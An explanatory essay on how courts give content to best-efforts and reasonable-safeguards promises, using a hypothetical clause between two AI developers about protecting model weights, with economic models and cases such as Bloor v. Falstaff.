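# Best-efforts and reasonable-safeguards promises: how courts give them content, and whether they could do so for AI safety pledges

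## Efforts promises and what a court can verify

An efforts clause is a contract term in which a party promises to try, to a stated degree, to achieve something, without promising to succeed. Common wordings are "best efforts", "reasonable efforts" and "commercially reasonable efforts". Promises of "reasonable care" or "reasonable safeguards" are similar. *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025), an economic study of how parties make breaches provable, notes that such language appears even in billion-dollar commercial contracts. Companies also use it in public pledges, which may not be contracts.

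It is hard to prove whether a company kept an efforts promise because effort cannot be measured directly. A buyer who ordered ten tons of steel can weigh the delivery, but a judge deciding whether a company tried hard enough has to rely on evidence of what it did or failed to do, such as budgets, emails, access logs and the recollections of staff.

Take two rival AI developers, A and B, each of which wants the other to guard its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, explained why thieves would want them. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who holds a copy of the weights needs only the model's design and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and escapes the developer's restrictions and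 monitoring. By RAND's count at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. A has its own reasons to care about B's locks. Whoever steals B's weights gains a product that competes with A's and, if the model is dangerous, a means of harming A along with everyone else. So the two developers sign this:

> Each developer will use best efforts to prevent theft of its model weights and will maintain reasonable safeguards consistent with industry-standard practice.

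This invented sentence is the model clause. When they sign it, each developer doubts that it could ever prove a breach by the other. How justified that doubt is depends first on what they have promised.

### Conduct and result

UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules of private law, distinguishes a duty to achieve a specific result from a duty of best efforts in its *Principles of International Commercial Contracts*. A duty of best efforts requires the efforts that "a reasonable person of the same kind" would make in the same circumstances. Parties tend to choose this duty when success is uncertain at the time they contract, according to Trans-Lex, an online collection of principles of cross-border commercial law. One example is a duty to obtain clearance from antitrust authorities, who may refuse no matter what the applicant does.

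Contracts do not always make clear which duty the parties meant. The UNIDROIT text, reprinted in Unilex's *Selected Bibliography by Article*, lists four factors to consider: how the contract expresses the obligation, the price and other terms, the degree of risk normally involved in achieving the result, and the other party's ability to influence performance. For the model clause, most of these favour a duty of conduct. The developers wrote "best efforts to prevent theft", and neither pays the other the price of a guarantee. The risk is high, since the likely thieves include governments. Only the last factor favours a duty of result, because B does not help run A's servers and A could not blame B for a failure there.

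The second half of the clause, to "maintain reasonable safeguards," is a little firmer because it requires the developer to have safeguards, not just good intentions. But it still does not promise that the safeguards will work.

A break-in, the most visible event, therefore does not settle whether anyone broke the promise. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a model made by its rival Anthropic, as CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. The work was part of a bug-hunting program, according to Rao (2026) in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. Had OpenAI guaranteed someone that no outsider would get in, the intrusion alone would prove the breach. Under an efforts promise it only starts an inquiry, since intruders sometimes defeat careful companies,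 which also invite researchers to look for holes. Enforcement is even harder when a developer neglects its security for a year but loses nothing by luck, because it has broken an efforts promise without any event that would alert the other side. Corrao and colleagues include this feature of legal practice in their model, where a party typically cannot establish breach by pointing to its loss and has to bring evidence of the underlying conduct.

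### What "unenforceable" can mean

People who call an efforts promise unenforceable may have any of three different complaints in mind, and the remedies for them differ.

One reason a claim may fail is that no binding promise exists. A contract requires agreement, an intention to create legal obligations and, in common-law countries, consideration, meaning that each side gives something in return for the other's promise. The model clause should meet these requirements because A and B exchanged promises in a signed document. If A had only posted the same sentence on its website, B would have given nothing in return, and A could argue that it was describing a policy. The statement may still have consequences under consumer-protection law, but B would not be suing on a contract.

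Another complaint is that such promises are too vague. A court must be able to distinguish at least some conduct that would satisfy the words from some that would not. A promise to "take security seriously" hardly allows this. "Industry-standard practice" does better because it refers the judge to facts outside the contract, provided that an industry standard exists. For model weights, the closest thing to a common measure is a scale of five security levels that RAND set out in 2024, running from defence against amateurs to defence against the best-resourced states, but a scale does not by itself set a required level. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which extends the scale from weights to the techniques behind them, calls its framework descriptive. It sets out what protection an organisation would need against a given attacker and leaves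 open which attackers the organisation ought to withstand. It also reports that the measures at its lower levels align closely with industry best practices. If the same holds for weights, a court could find a minimum standard in the model clause, but much of what the clause requires beyond that minimum would remain undefined.

The remaining objection is that B may hold a binding promise with definite content and still be unable to prove that A broke it, or what B lost as a result. If thieves take A's weights, B is harmed because a stranger now has a model like A's, but that harm is hard to value in money. Judges can order a party to perform, but they hesitate to issue orders that would require them to supervise a company's daily work. The parties can reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on the sum owed for a breach.

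A drafter who confuses these complaints will fix the wrong one. Signatures and an exchange of promises make a pledge binding, and definitions give it content, but neither gives B any of A's internal documents.

### Observable, verifiable, partially verifiable

Economists who study contracts call a fact *observable* if the parties themselves know it, and *verifiable* if a party can prove it to a court or other outside decision-maker at a tolerable cost. Scott and Triantis (2005), in *Harnessing Litigation by Contract Design*, quote the economist Oliver Hart on the difference. Anyone could read Hart's book and judge its quality, but he and Oxford University Press tied his royalties to sales. They could hardly have tied them to quality, because in a dispute neither could easily have proved whether the book met a set standard.

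The model clause involves facts of both sorts. A court can verify whether A required two people to approve every copying of its weights on a given date, because the access settings and logs record it. But suppose that the two developers' heads of security speak every month, and over a winter both come to know that A's head of security has lost interest. He gives the hard problems to junior staff and approves reviews with little scrutiny, while the budget, headcount and signed forms stay the same. Both developers know that these are not best efforts, but neither has evidence to put before a judge, so the fact is observable but not verifiable.

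Whether A used "best efforts" over the whole life of the contract lies between the two. It is *partially verifiable*, meaning that a party can prove it only in some cases, or only with error, so a court can detect gross breaches but will miss small ones. Corrao and colleagues give an exact condition for when proof is possible. One party can show that the other departed from the promised conduct only if the actual conduct produced evidence that the promised conduct could not have produced. Leaving the weights on a server open to the internet meets this condition. A security team working at 90% of its capacity probably does not, because it produces much the same paperwork as a team working at full capacity. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, whom Scott and Triantis cite, treats verifiability as "a matter of degree".

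Rival AI developers are in a worse position than Hart and his publisher, who could both read the book. RAND notes that AI organisations hold security information they cannot responsibly share with outsiders. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published online by the research organisation FAR.AI, placed most leading developers between levels two and three of RAND's scale, but warned that this was an estimate because no one publishes the figures. B therefore cannot even observe much of what it would need to know about A until a lawsuit, or an audit right in the contract, forces A to disclose it.

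### How a civil court finds facts

Scott and Triantis stress that common-law courts, which do not conduct their own investigations, get their information almost entirely from the parties, and that procedure determines which party must produce what.

B begins with a pleading, a document that sets out facts that would amount to a breach if true. In American federal courts, a judge can dismiss the case at this point if those facts do not make the claim plausible. This is an obstacle for claims under an efforts clause, because the decisive facts are internal to A and B has not yet seen A's files. B therefore needs a lead, such as a theft that became public, a former employee, or a damaging passage in one of A's publications.

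If the claim survives, each side must disclose relevant documents (Americans call this discovery), within limits of cost and proportion, but not confidential communications with its lawyers. American procedure also lets lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial. When the parties are competitors, judges commonly restrict who may read trade secrets, so B's outside lawyers and experts might study A's security plans while B's own engineers could not. Disclosure is B's best means of proving what only A knows, but it is slow and expensive, and it covers only what someone wrote down or remembers.

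At trial, witnesses testify and are cross-examined. On technical matters each side usually hires its own expert, who explains the evidence and gives an opinion on it. In England the expert's first duty is to the court, though the party still chooses the expert. The judge or jury then decides on the balance of probabilities, which means asking whether the alleged fact is more likely true than not. A judge who puts the chance of a breach at 55 percent must find for B. As claimant, B bears the burden of proof, so A wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. B must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable fact-finder to infer a breach, and must then persuade the judge or jury that a breach occurred.

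Presumptions can shift this burden. Scott and Triantis describe a shipper who hands goods in sound condition to one carrier and gets them back damaged from a second. Courts presume that the damage happened while the second carrier had the goods, unless that carrier shows otherwise. Whatever they may say officially, courts also often draw inferences against a party that fails to present evidence that might have cleared it. These inferences matter a good deal when one side holds nearly all the records.

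The "more likely than not" standard allows for some mistakes. A court may find a breach by a developer that in fact did its best, or clear one that did not. Both are real risks with an efforts clause, and better evidence is the main protection against them.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Logs and system settings can establish who could read the weights, when, and with whose approval. These facts are narrow, but they are easy to check and hard to dispute. Under the model clause, they can prove that a particular safeguard was missing, but not whether a developer that had the usual safeguards could have done more.

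Internal documents prove more because they can show what a company knew and what it decided. A message in which a manager refuses an engineer's request for a safeguard because of its cost is about as close to direct evidence of effort as a court will get. More often the judge must rely on provable proxies for effort, such as a security budget. Published documents are also evidence, and may help either side. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in an August 2026 risk report that its security for its more capable models was not good enough, and that sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel techniques were "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer met that standard. If a party to the model clause wrote this, its opponent would quote the admission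 to argue that the party had not used "best efforts", and the party would quote the remark about other developers to argue that it had followed "industry-standard practice". Public versions may also be incomplete. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on publication and redactions, and in a lawsuit the opponent would ask for the unredacted text.

Witnesses can describe what no record captures, such as the head of security who had lost interest, but their memories are fallible and former employees may have grievances. Their testimony is perhaps most useful as an initial lead. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts how an outside tip in April 2026 alerted Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and were using its models outside their assigned work.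 The route stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took model weights. Under a clause like the model clause, both sides would rely on this account, the claimant citing the weeks of open access as evidence of poor safeguards and the developer citing the 90-minute containment as evidence of good ones.

Comparisons with other companies bear directly on "industry-standard practice", but they are the hardest evidence to get because those companies are usually not parties to the lawsuit. Outside assessments are an imperfect substitute. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, in the article that Faisal summarises, that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, which is enough to stop criminal gangs but not a capable state. Anthropic objected that RAND had made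 the assessments without access to its internal systems. That objection would carry weight in court, so B would have to ask the court to order the access that outside reviewers lack.

Expert witnesses can help the judge assess the other evidence by explaining what a log entry means, whether a missing control was elementary, and what a stronger one would have cost. If A left out something that nearly every competent security team does, B's expert will say so and A's expert will struggle to disagree. Experts will disagree about whether A, given its budget and deadlines, should have had protections strong enough to defend against a foreign intelligence service. A judge has little independent means of choosing between two qualified experts on that question, and if the judge cannot choose, B loses because it bears the burden of proof.

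## Economic theory of deliberately vague contract terms

Given these difficulties of proof, the simplest economic theory of contracts predicts that B would not sign the model clause. On that theory, parties include only the duties whose breach they can prove, because nobody has a reason to keep a promise that no court can check. Effort is the textbook example of a duty they should leave out.

Commercial parties often leave vague terms in their contracts. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, searched a university database of 24,965 contracts and found "best efforts" in 4,328 of them, about 17 percent, and the word "reasonable" in more than half. Parties also pay lawyers to negotiate variants such as "reasonable best efforts" and "commercially reasonable efforts", which suggests that at least some of them think the wording has meaning.

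Some of this vagueness may result from haste or tact. Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, note that investment bankers often earn their fee only if the parties sign, so they have little patience for a long argument over wording. A party that asks for precision may also look as if it expects a dispute, and B might hesitate to demand a list of security controls for that reason. But Choi and Triantis doubt that these explanations account for much, because in company takeovers the same parties specify, to the dollar, what a buyer must pay for walking away, which is at least as awkward to discuss. Economists have therefore looked for reasons why well-advised parties might choose vague words on purpose.

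### Acting as a single owner would

Charles Goetz and Robert Scott gave an early answer in *Principles of Relational Contracts*, a 1981 article about long-term dealings in which the parties cannot spell out their duties at the start. They urged courts to read "best efforts" as the effort that one company owning both sides would make, so as to maximise the parties' joint wealth. In a dispute that Scott and Triantis use as an example, the brewer Falstaff had bought most of the distribution network of another brewer, Ballantine, and owed the seller 50 cents for every barrel it sold over six years. Suppose that one more barrel would have earned Falstaff 30 cents before this royalty. The two firms together would gain 30 cents from the sale, but Falstaff would lose 20, so it would not bother. A promise of "best efforts" to keep sales high, read as Goetz and Scott proposed, would require Falstaff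 to make the sale.

The model clause has the same structure. Suppose that spending another $10 million on security at A would prevent expected losses of $6 million to A and $7 million to B. A would not spend the money if it considered only its own losses, but a single owner of both developers would, because it would avoid $13 million in expected losses. "Best efforts" therefore requires A to spend the money, which gives the term a definite meaning, at least in principle.

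Whether a judge can apply that meaning is more doubtful, since it depends on figures in the parties' heads and files. Triantis (2002) remarks in *The Efficiency of Vague Contract Terms* that Scott himself seems to have lost faith in the courts' ability to do it. In 1992 the law professor Alan Schwartz reviewed a sample of litigated cases and concluded that courts generally accept any effort above zero from a distributor. Scott and Triantis respond with decisions that demanded more, including one that held buyers to the effort that would have been prudent if certain receivables (sums owed by customers) had been their own. In the beer case, the judge could also compare Falstaff's sales with those of two other brewers of similar size in the same region that made and distributed their own beer. A judge hearing B's claim against A would have no similar comparison, because no company owns two rival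 AI developers.

### Deciding now or deciding later

Goetz and Scott explain what a vague term should mean, but not why the parties would leave a judge to work that out. The usual explanation starts from Louis Kaplow's 1992 article on the drafting of laws. A *rule*, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, settles what the law requires before anyone acts. A *standard*, such as a duty to drive no faster than is reasonable, leaves a court to decide most of that afterwards. Rules are expensive to write when they must cover many different situations, and standards are expensive to apply. A lawmaker should therefore lean towards a standard when circumstances vary widely and enforcement is cheap.

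Scott and Triantis apply this to contracts. *Front-end costs* come from foreseeing what might happen, bargaining over it and writing it down. *Back-end costs* come from enforcement, and include the harm done by judicial mistakes. Vague wording lowers front-end costs but raises back-end costs. This is often worthwhile, because the parties always pay front-end costs but pay for a trial only if a dispute arises and they fail to settle it. For example, a full schedule of security controls for the model clause might take $2 million of lawyers' and engineers' time, while a lawsuit over "reasonable safeguards" might cost the two sides $20 million in total. If they put the chance of such a lawsuit at 5 percent, the vague wording saves them $2 million at an expected cost of $1 million.

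Vague terms postpone the choice of proxies, the facts from which a court infers performance. Courts need proxies even under a precise term, because they never observe performance directly. If a contract calls for a part weighing ten pounds, the seller brings witnesses who weighed it, and the judge only has to decide whom to believe. But if it calls for a part of "merchantable quality", the judge must first decide whether weight matters, and how much it matters compared with strength or finish. Likewise, if a clause requires two people to approve every copying of the model weights, the judge can go straight to the access logs, but if it requires "reasonable safeguards", the judge must first decide whether a reasonable developer would have required two-person approval. Scott and Triantis describe a vague term as marking out a space within which the court picks its proxies, a space that grows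 as the term gets vaguer.

The parties to a contract can choose a proxy when they sign or leave the choice to a court. When they sign, they know their own business and both want the contract to work. By the time of a trial they know still more, but each will argue for whatever proxy helps its side, so the choice falls to a judge who knows less than either but has hindsight. A long-term jet fuel contract between Gulf Oil and Eastern Air Lines shows why hindsight can be useful. It tied the price to a published figure for one kind of crude oil. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, government regulation cut the link between that figure and the market price, and the court declined to substitute another index. A list of security controls can go out of date in much the same way when attackers change their methods. Scott and Triantis suggest that parties name a proxy and let the court replace it if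 it fails, for instance by adding "or any other appropriate index". Some franchise agreements are more precise and measure a franchisee's sales effort against the sales of similar outlets, so the court doesn't have to find a comparator.

A court's hindsight gives a party useful guidance only if the uncertainty is resolved before the party has to act, because only then can the party predict which proxy the court will pick. With security, A has to choose its locks before it knows which attack will come. Scott and Triantis accept that in such a case the court's later knowledge may be a disadvantage, even without people's tendency to think that whatever happened was easy to foresee.

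Not knowing the test in advance can also discourage a party from working only toward what will be measured. Scott and Triantis give the example of a teacher, who is more likely to "teach to the test" if the employment contract makes test scores the measure of performance than if they are one measure among several. Triantis points to baseball, where contracts rarely pay a player per home run, because he might then try for one when the team needs something else. Contracts more often pay a bonus for being chosen as an All-Star, which reflects a judgment of his whole play. Similarly, if the model clause listed forty controls, A would have reason to perfect those and neglect any others.

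Triantis extends this point to evidence. Between signing and performance, a party can spend money on performing or on preparing to look as if it had performed, by creating helpful records, destroying damaging ones or sponsoring friendly research. If the term is precise, the party knows which evidence to prepare. Under a vague term, it has to discount each piece by the chance that the court will give it no weight, so preparing evidence is less worthwhile. But a developer that does not know what a court will look at may decide to document everything, and Choi and Triantis themselves say that uncertainty tempts parties to prepare a broader range of evidence. Nobody in this literature has measured which effect is larger.

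### Lawsuits as a filter

Choi and Triantis show that vague terms persist even in the largest deals, where a few more days of drafting cost almost nothing compared with the sums at stake. Saving on drafting therefore cannot be the only reason for vagueness. They study the "material adverse change" clause, which lets the buyer of a company withdraw if the company's business seriously worsens before the sale is complete. The parties could write a threshold for earnings or share price in one line, and a court could check it at almost no cost. Lawyers called for such thresholds after the attacks of September 2001 and again after the financial crisis of 2008, yet parties to multi-billion-dollar takeovers seldom adopted them.

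Choi and Triantis's explanation builds on Triantis's earlier article, which treats the decision to litigate as a signal. Suppose a seller has agreed to supply an item for $10, and the buyer values it at $13. The seller's cost is either $12 or $14, and the contract excuses delivery if it is $14, which is more than the item is worth to the buyer. A seller whose cost is $12 loses $2 by delivering and would like to pretend that the cost was $14. A seller whose cost is $14 loses $4. If persuading a court costs either seller $3, whether or not the claim is true, only the second would pay it, to avoid the $4 loss. The excuse therefore goes only to the seller entitled to it, even though the court cannot tell a true claim from a false one.

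Choi and Triantis apply the same reasoning to takeovers. In their example, a buyer values a company at $100 million, or at $50 million if the company suffers a setback before the sale closes. The seller can prevent the setback for $40 million. Doing so is worthwhile because it leaves the parties $60 million to share instead of $50 million, but the seller will do it only if a setback would cost it the full price.

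In the first version of the example, the contract uses a precise threshold that costs nothing to check and correctly indicates 75 percent of the time whether a setback occurred. At a price of $100 million, a seller who takes the precaution keeps $60 million. If the seller does nothing, there is a 25 percent chance that the threshold misses the setback and the buyer must pay $100 million, and a 75 percent chance that the parties renegotiate the price to $50 million. The seller does nothing because that brings in $62.5 million on average.

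They then replace the threshold with a vague clause, enforced by a court that is right only 60 percent of the time, with legal costs of $25 million for each side. After a setback, the company is worth $40 million to the seller, who would therefore gain $60 million by forcing the sale through at the old price. The seller would win only if the court made a mistake, which has a 40 percent chance, so a suit worth $24 million would cost $25 million. The seller therefore accepts $50 million without suing, and would have done better to spend the $40 million on prevention. The costly, less accurate court gives the seller a stronger incentive to prevent setbacks than the free, more accurate threshold does, because the seller benefits automatically from the threshold's mistakes but has to pay for a lawsuit to benefit from the court's.

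The result is ingenious but fragile. If the seller's costs were $23 million instead of $25 million, the undeserving seller would sue. With the original numbers, a deserving seller would not sue either, since a 60 percent chance of gaining $20 million does not cover the cost. The buyer does not exploit this weakness only because Choi and Triantis let the seller dictate the terms of any renegotiation. They present the example to show what is possible, and say that the ratio of litigation costs to the amount at stake is what matters in general.

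That ratio is a problem for the model clause. Suppose that A must pay B an agreed $200 million for a breach and that the court is right 60 percent of the time. B will sue over a real breach if suing costs less than $120 million, and will not sue an innocent A if suing costs more than $80 million. The filter therefore works only if suing costs B between $80 million and $120 million, far more than an ordinary lawsuit. If the court is right 90 percent of the time, the range widens to between $20 million and $180 million. The parties could instead reduce the agreed sum. If it were $20 million, the filter would work with the less accurate court when suing costs $8 million to $12 million, but the threat of paying $20 million will not induce A to spend $100 million on security.

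A deeper problem is that the filter depends on the person deciding whether to sue knowing the truth, which they reveal by paying or declining to pay the cost of a lawsuit. The seller of a company knows whether it took precautions. In the model clause, B decides whether to sue but cannot observe what A does internally. If B does not know whether A broke its promise, high costs will discourage justified and unjustified claims alike.

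### The arithmetic of an uncertain standard

In all of these explanations, courts make mistakes. How much this weakens a promise depends partly on whether the person who made it has two options or many.

Scott and Triantis give an example in which a seller can finish an item with an ordinary veneer or with a premium one that costs $200 more to make. The seller must pay $400 if a court finds that the premium veneer was missing. Even a court that makes mistakes can give the seller enough reason to use the premium veneer. Suppose it finds a breach 75 percent of the time when the veneer is ordinary and just under 25 percent of the time when it is premium. Choosing the premium veneer then lowers the seller's expected payment from $300 to just under $100, a saving slightly larger than the extra $200 cost. More frequent errors would weaken this incentive, and if the gap between the two probabilities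 fell below 50 percentage points, the seller would use the ordinary veneer.

Effort, however, is a matter of degree, and a developer that fears a mistake can add a margin of safety. Richard Craswell and John Calfee worked out the consequences in a well-known 1986 article. An earlier version, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell 1985), covers the case of a fixed fine, which fits a contract with an agreed sum for breach.

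Let a developer spend *e* million dollars on security beyond what its own interest would lead it to spend. The court does not see *e*. It sees *e* plus a random error drawn from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. About two times in three, then, the court's estimate lies within σ of the truth. The court finds a breach if its estimate falls below a standard *s*, and the developer then pays a sanction *D*. The developer chooses *e* to minimise its expected total cost:

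e + D × Φ((s − e)/σ)

Φ is the normal distribution function. Here it gives the probability that the court's estimate falls below the standard. One more dollar of effort costs a dollar and lowers the expected sanction by (D/σ) × φ((s − e)/σ), where φ is the height of the bell curve. The developer keeps spending as long as that saving exceeds a dollar, and stops where the two are equal:

e = s + σ × √(2 ln(D/(σ√(2π))))

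This is the best choice only if it also costs less than spending nothing and accepting the likely sanction. The results below are in millions of dollars and use a standard of 100.

| Noise (σ) | Sanction (D) | Spending (e) | Chance of a finding of breach | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| 20 | 200 | 133 | 5% | 143 |
| 50 | 200 | 148 | 17% | 182 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 84% | 168 |
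| 100 | 600 | 232 | 9% | 288 |

With a perfect court, the developer spends exactly $100 million, because spending any less would incur the whole sanction and spending more would bring no benefit. If the court's judgment has noise of $20 million, a developer that spends $100 million has an even chance of losing. Spending another $1 million lowers that chance by about two percentage points, which is worth $4 million. The benefit of each further million then falls, so the developer keeps spending until it reaches about $133 million, where another $1 million brings only $1 million in benefit.

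With noise of 50, the first million spent above the standard saves only $1.6 million, but the return on further spending falls more slowly because the developer must go much further above the standard to be safe. It therefore spends about $148 million, and still has a one-in-six chance of losing a case it should win.

When the noise is 100, effort affects the verdict so little that an extra $1 million of spending never saves more than $0.8 million, so the developer does best to spend nothing and risk being held liable. Spending peaks when the noise is a little under 50 and is still about 145 when the noise reaches 60, but just above 60 it drops to zero because doing nothing becomes cheaper. Moderate error therefore leads to too much effort and large error to none, even though the court is as likely to overestimate effort as to underestimate it in every row of the table. Calfee and Craswell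 stress this because earlier writers had assumed that unbiased mistakes would cancel out.

A larger sanction can restore the incentive to spend. With noise of 100, a sanction of a little over 280 makes spending worthwhile again, at about 148, and a sanction of 600 raises it to about 232. As long as there is any noise, no sanction makes the developer spend exactly the standard of 100. The developer spends either more than that or nothing. The traditional advice for wrongdoers who often escape is to divide the penalty by the chance of catching them. Calfee and Craswell show that for a fixed fine this is right only when a person has just two options, such as committing a murder or not.

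They also consider changing the standard itself. With noise of 20 and a sanction of 200, parties who want spending of 100 should set the standard at about 67, because a cautious developer will spend the rest anyway. This would be a reason to write "reasonable efforts" when one wants something close to best efforts, but only if judges treat the two phrases differently, and Scott and Triantis are not sure that they do.

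How a court measures damages also affects how much a developer spends on security. Under the formula, a developer that spends a dollar less than the standard requires pays as much in damages as one that spends nothing, so developers overspend to avoid falling just short. Calfee and Craswell compare this with a rule under which the party in breach pays only for the additional harm its shortfall caused. A near miss then costs almost nothing, so this reason to overspend disappears and uncertainty leads only to too little care. The choice between an agreed lump sum and ordinary compensation may therefore decide whether the model clause produces too much security or too little.

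Over-compliance can be a waste for the two parties, since the extra spending protects the developer from a verdict but may do little to protect the weights. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that a rise in uncertainty changes a firm's conduct only slightly but makes the firm distinctly worse off. They say this is why large companies lobby for clear rules, and even accept less favourable rules in exchange for clarity. The table is consistent with their claim that the firm ends up worse off, since raising noise from 20 to 50 increases spending by 15 and the developer's expected total cost by 39.

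Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, see an advantage in the same noise. Under a single clear standard, firms with very different costs all choose exactly the required level of protection. Under a blurred standard, a firm with low protection costs has reason to do more. In the formula, with noise of 50, a developer buys about 148 units of protection, and one that pays half as much per unit buys about 176. With a perfect court, both would buy 100.

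### What the formula takes for granted

The first assumption is that the court's estimate of effort bears some relation to actual effort. Scott and Triantis point out that if it doesn't, a promise of effort changes nothing. The developer's decision also depends on what it believes about the court, so a well-informed court has no effect on a developer that thinks judges rule at random. A consistent bias is easier to handle than noise. If judges who know that a theft took place always underrate the developer's earlier security by $20 million, the developer acts as though the standard were $120 million.

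The formula takes the sanction, *D*, as given. Under the model clause, A and B would probably have to agree on the sum in advance, because B's loss is so hard to value. Courts in common-law countries may refuse to enforce a sum that they regard as a penalty, so A and B could not count on raising it from $200 million to $600 million to make up for judges being bad at measuring effort.

Finally, the formula assumes that somebody sues over every shortfall the court would notice. Even with noise as low as 20, if A puts the chance that B will sue below about 70 percent, A's cheapest course is to spend nothing on account of the clause. B has reasons not to sue even if it learns of a breach. It must pay its own lawyers, and because it has made the same promise to A, a lawsuit would invite A's lawyers to ask for B's security files. For a promise made only to the public, *D* would be zero unless a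 regulator or someone else with a right to sue supplied it.

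## Court decisions on efforts clauses that set no benchmark

Court decisions are the main evidence on whether judges can tell if someone kept a promise of effort. The most useful ones involve contracts that said "best" or "reasonable" efforts and little else, because the judges had to find their own measure.

### A promise that nobody wrote down

American accounts of the subject usually begin with a contract that did not mention effort. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon, a fashion designer, gave Otis Wood the exclusive right to market her endorsements for at least a year from April 1915, in return for half the profits. According to Wood, she then endorsed fabrics and dresses without telling him and kept the money. When he sued, she argued that they had no contract because he had not promised to do anything.

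In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon*, Cardozo (1917) rejected this argument, writing for a four-to-three majority of New York's highest court. Lady Duff-Gordon had given up the right to sell her endorsements through anyone else, and her only pay was a share of what Wood earned, so if he did nothing she would get nothing. Cardozo thought the parties could not have intended such a bargain and concluded that Wood had implicitly promised "reasonable efforts" to bring in profits.

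Wood, the plaintiff, owed the duty, and the designer did not complain that he had been idle. Cardozo needed Wood's promise only to show that he had given something in exchange for the designer's, so he never had to say how much effort was reasonable. His reasoning also depends on that exchange, so it would not help someone who relies on a public pledge.

### How Ballantine's trustee proved a lack of effort

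Sixty years later, federal judges in New York did have to decide how much effort was enough. Falstaff bought the Ballantine beer brands in March 1972 for $4 million plus a royalty of 50 cents a barrel, and promised to use "its best efforts to promote and maintain a high volume of sales". The contract set no sales target. For three years Falstaff ran the brands much as the previous owner had, spending about $1 million a year on advertising and delivering to small shops and bars in its own trucks. By its own account, it lost $22 million on them. In the spring of 1975 Paul Kalmanovitz, a businessman with 40 years in brewing, rescued Falstaff from a cash crisis and took control.

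Kalmanovitz cut Ballantine's advertising budget to about $115,000, reduced the sales staff, and closed four of the six depots from which Falstaff supplied retailers. One of the closed depots, in North Bergen, New Jersey, had served at least 15,000 shops and bars. Ballantine's sales in 1977 were 63 percent lower than in 1974. By then Ballantine's former owner was in bankruptcy, and its trustee, James Bloor, sued.

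Five national brewers were taking business from small ones everywhere, so the fall in sales did not settle whether Falstaff had used its best efforts. The trial judge's decision, *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corporation* (Brieant, 1978), relied more on how Falstaff had made its choices. Nobody had studied how closing the North Bergen depot would affect Ballantine, and Falstaff's president testified that the company was prepared to lose the whole New York area. The distributor that took over in New York City served at most 2,000 of the old accounts and owned a competing beer. In the autumn of 1975 an importer, Guinness-Harp, offered to buy Ballantine at Falstaff's price and supply about 13,000 of the city's 15,000 licensed retailers. Falstaff turned it down to protect the new distributor from competition. Falstaff also stopped setting goals for its salesmen.

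Those last two decisions hurt Falstaff's case most, because the better course would have cost it nothing. A brewer doing its best might still have closed a depot that lost $2.2 million a year, but it would probably not have refused a free route into its largest market. Falstaff also had a motive to neglect Ballantine. The two beers differed only in their labels, but Falstaff earned about $4.20 more on a barrel of its own brand, even before the royalty. Falstaff argued that it had raised the number of Ballantine distributors from 106 to 644, but Brieant gave this little weight because sales had fallen as the number rose. The contract set no measure of effort, so he could choose a better one than the number of distributors.

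On appeal, Falstaff argued that it did not have to do anything that would cause more than trivial losses. Friendly (1979), in *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corporation*, upheld the trial judge but held that Falstaff could give reasonable consideration to its own interests and did not have to spend itself into bankruptcy. Once the danger of insolvency had passed, however, it had at least to explore whether it could slow the decline in Ballantine sales without substantial losses. Falstaff could let sales of its own brands collapse if that raised its profits, but it could not do the same with Ballantine, because the royalty on each barrel was part of the price it had agreed to pay for the Ballantine brands. It was therefore no defence that Falstaff had treated Ballantine like its own brands. By the same reasoning, developer A could not answer a claim under the model clause by showing that it guards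 its weights as well as it guards its other secrets.

Friendly also eased the trustee's burden of proof. Bloor had to show only that Falstaff "simply didn't care about Ballantine's volume" and let it plummet as long as that suited its overall profit. He did not have to show which steps Falstaff should have taken. Falstaff then had to prove that it could have done nothing significant for Ballantine without financial disaster. A similar shift in the burden would help developer B, which cannot design A's security programme for it, though B would have no public evidence comparable to Ballantine's sales figures.

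Brieant calculated damages by comparing Ballantine's sales with those of the two similar regional brewers, Schaefer and Rheingold. Their combined sales in 1977 were 70 percent of the 1974 level, while Ballantine's were 37 percent. He attributed the gap in each year to the breach. After deductions, including one for sales that had depended on bribes and other illegal practices, he awarded $628,528. Friendly conceded that this might be too much, since Falstaff did not have to do everything its competitors did, but he thought the party in breach should bear the uncertainty.

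### Whether the contract must supply the measure

Friendly complained that New York law on best efforts was "far from clear", and the state's courts still disagree about when a bare efforts clause is too vague to enforce. In *Commercial division update*, the New York litigators Hall and Archer (2023) report that the state's regional appeal courts largely agree that a judge needs objective criteria to measure effort, but disagree about where those criteria may come from. In Manhattan, appeal judges refused in 2004 to enforce a clause against the broadcaster CBS because the clause itself set out no criteria, and they did the same in another case in 2008. The appeal court that covers Brooklyn has accepted since 1980 that the circumstances can supply the criteria, though it has sometimes found that they did not.

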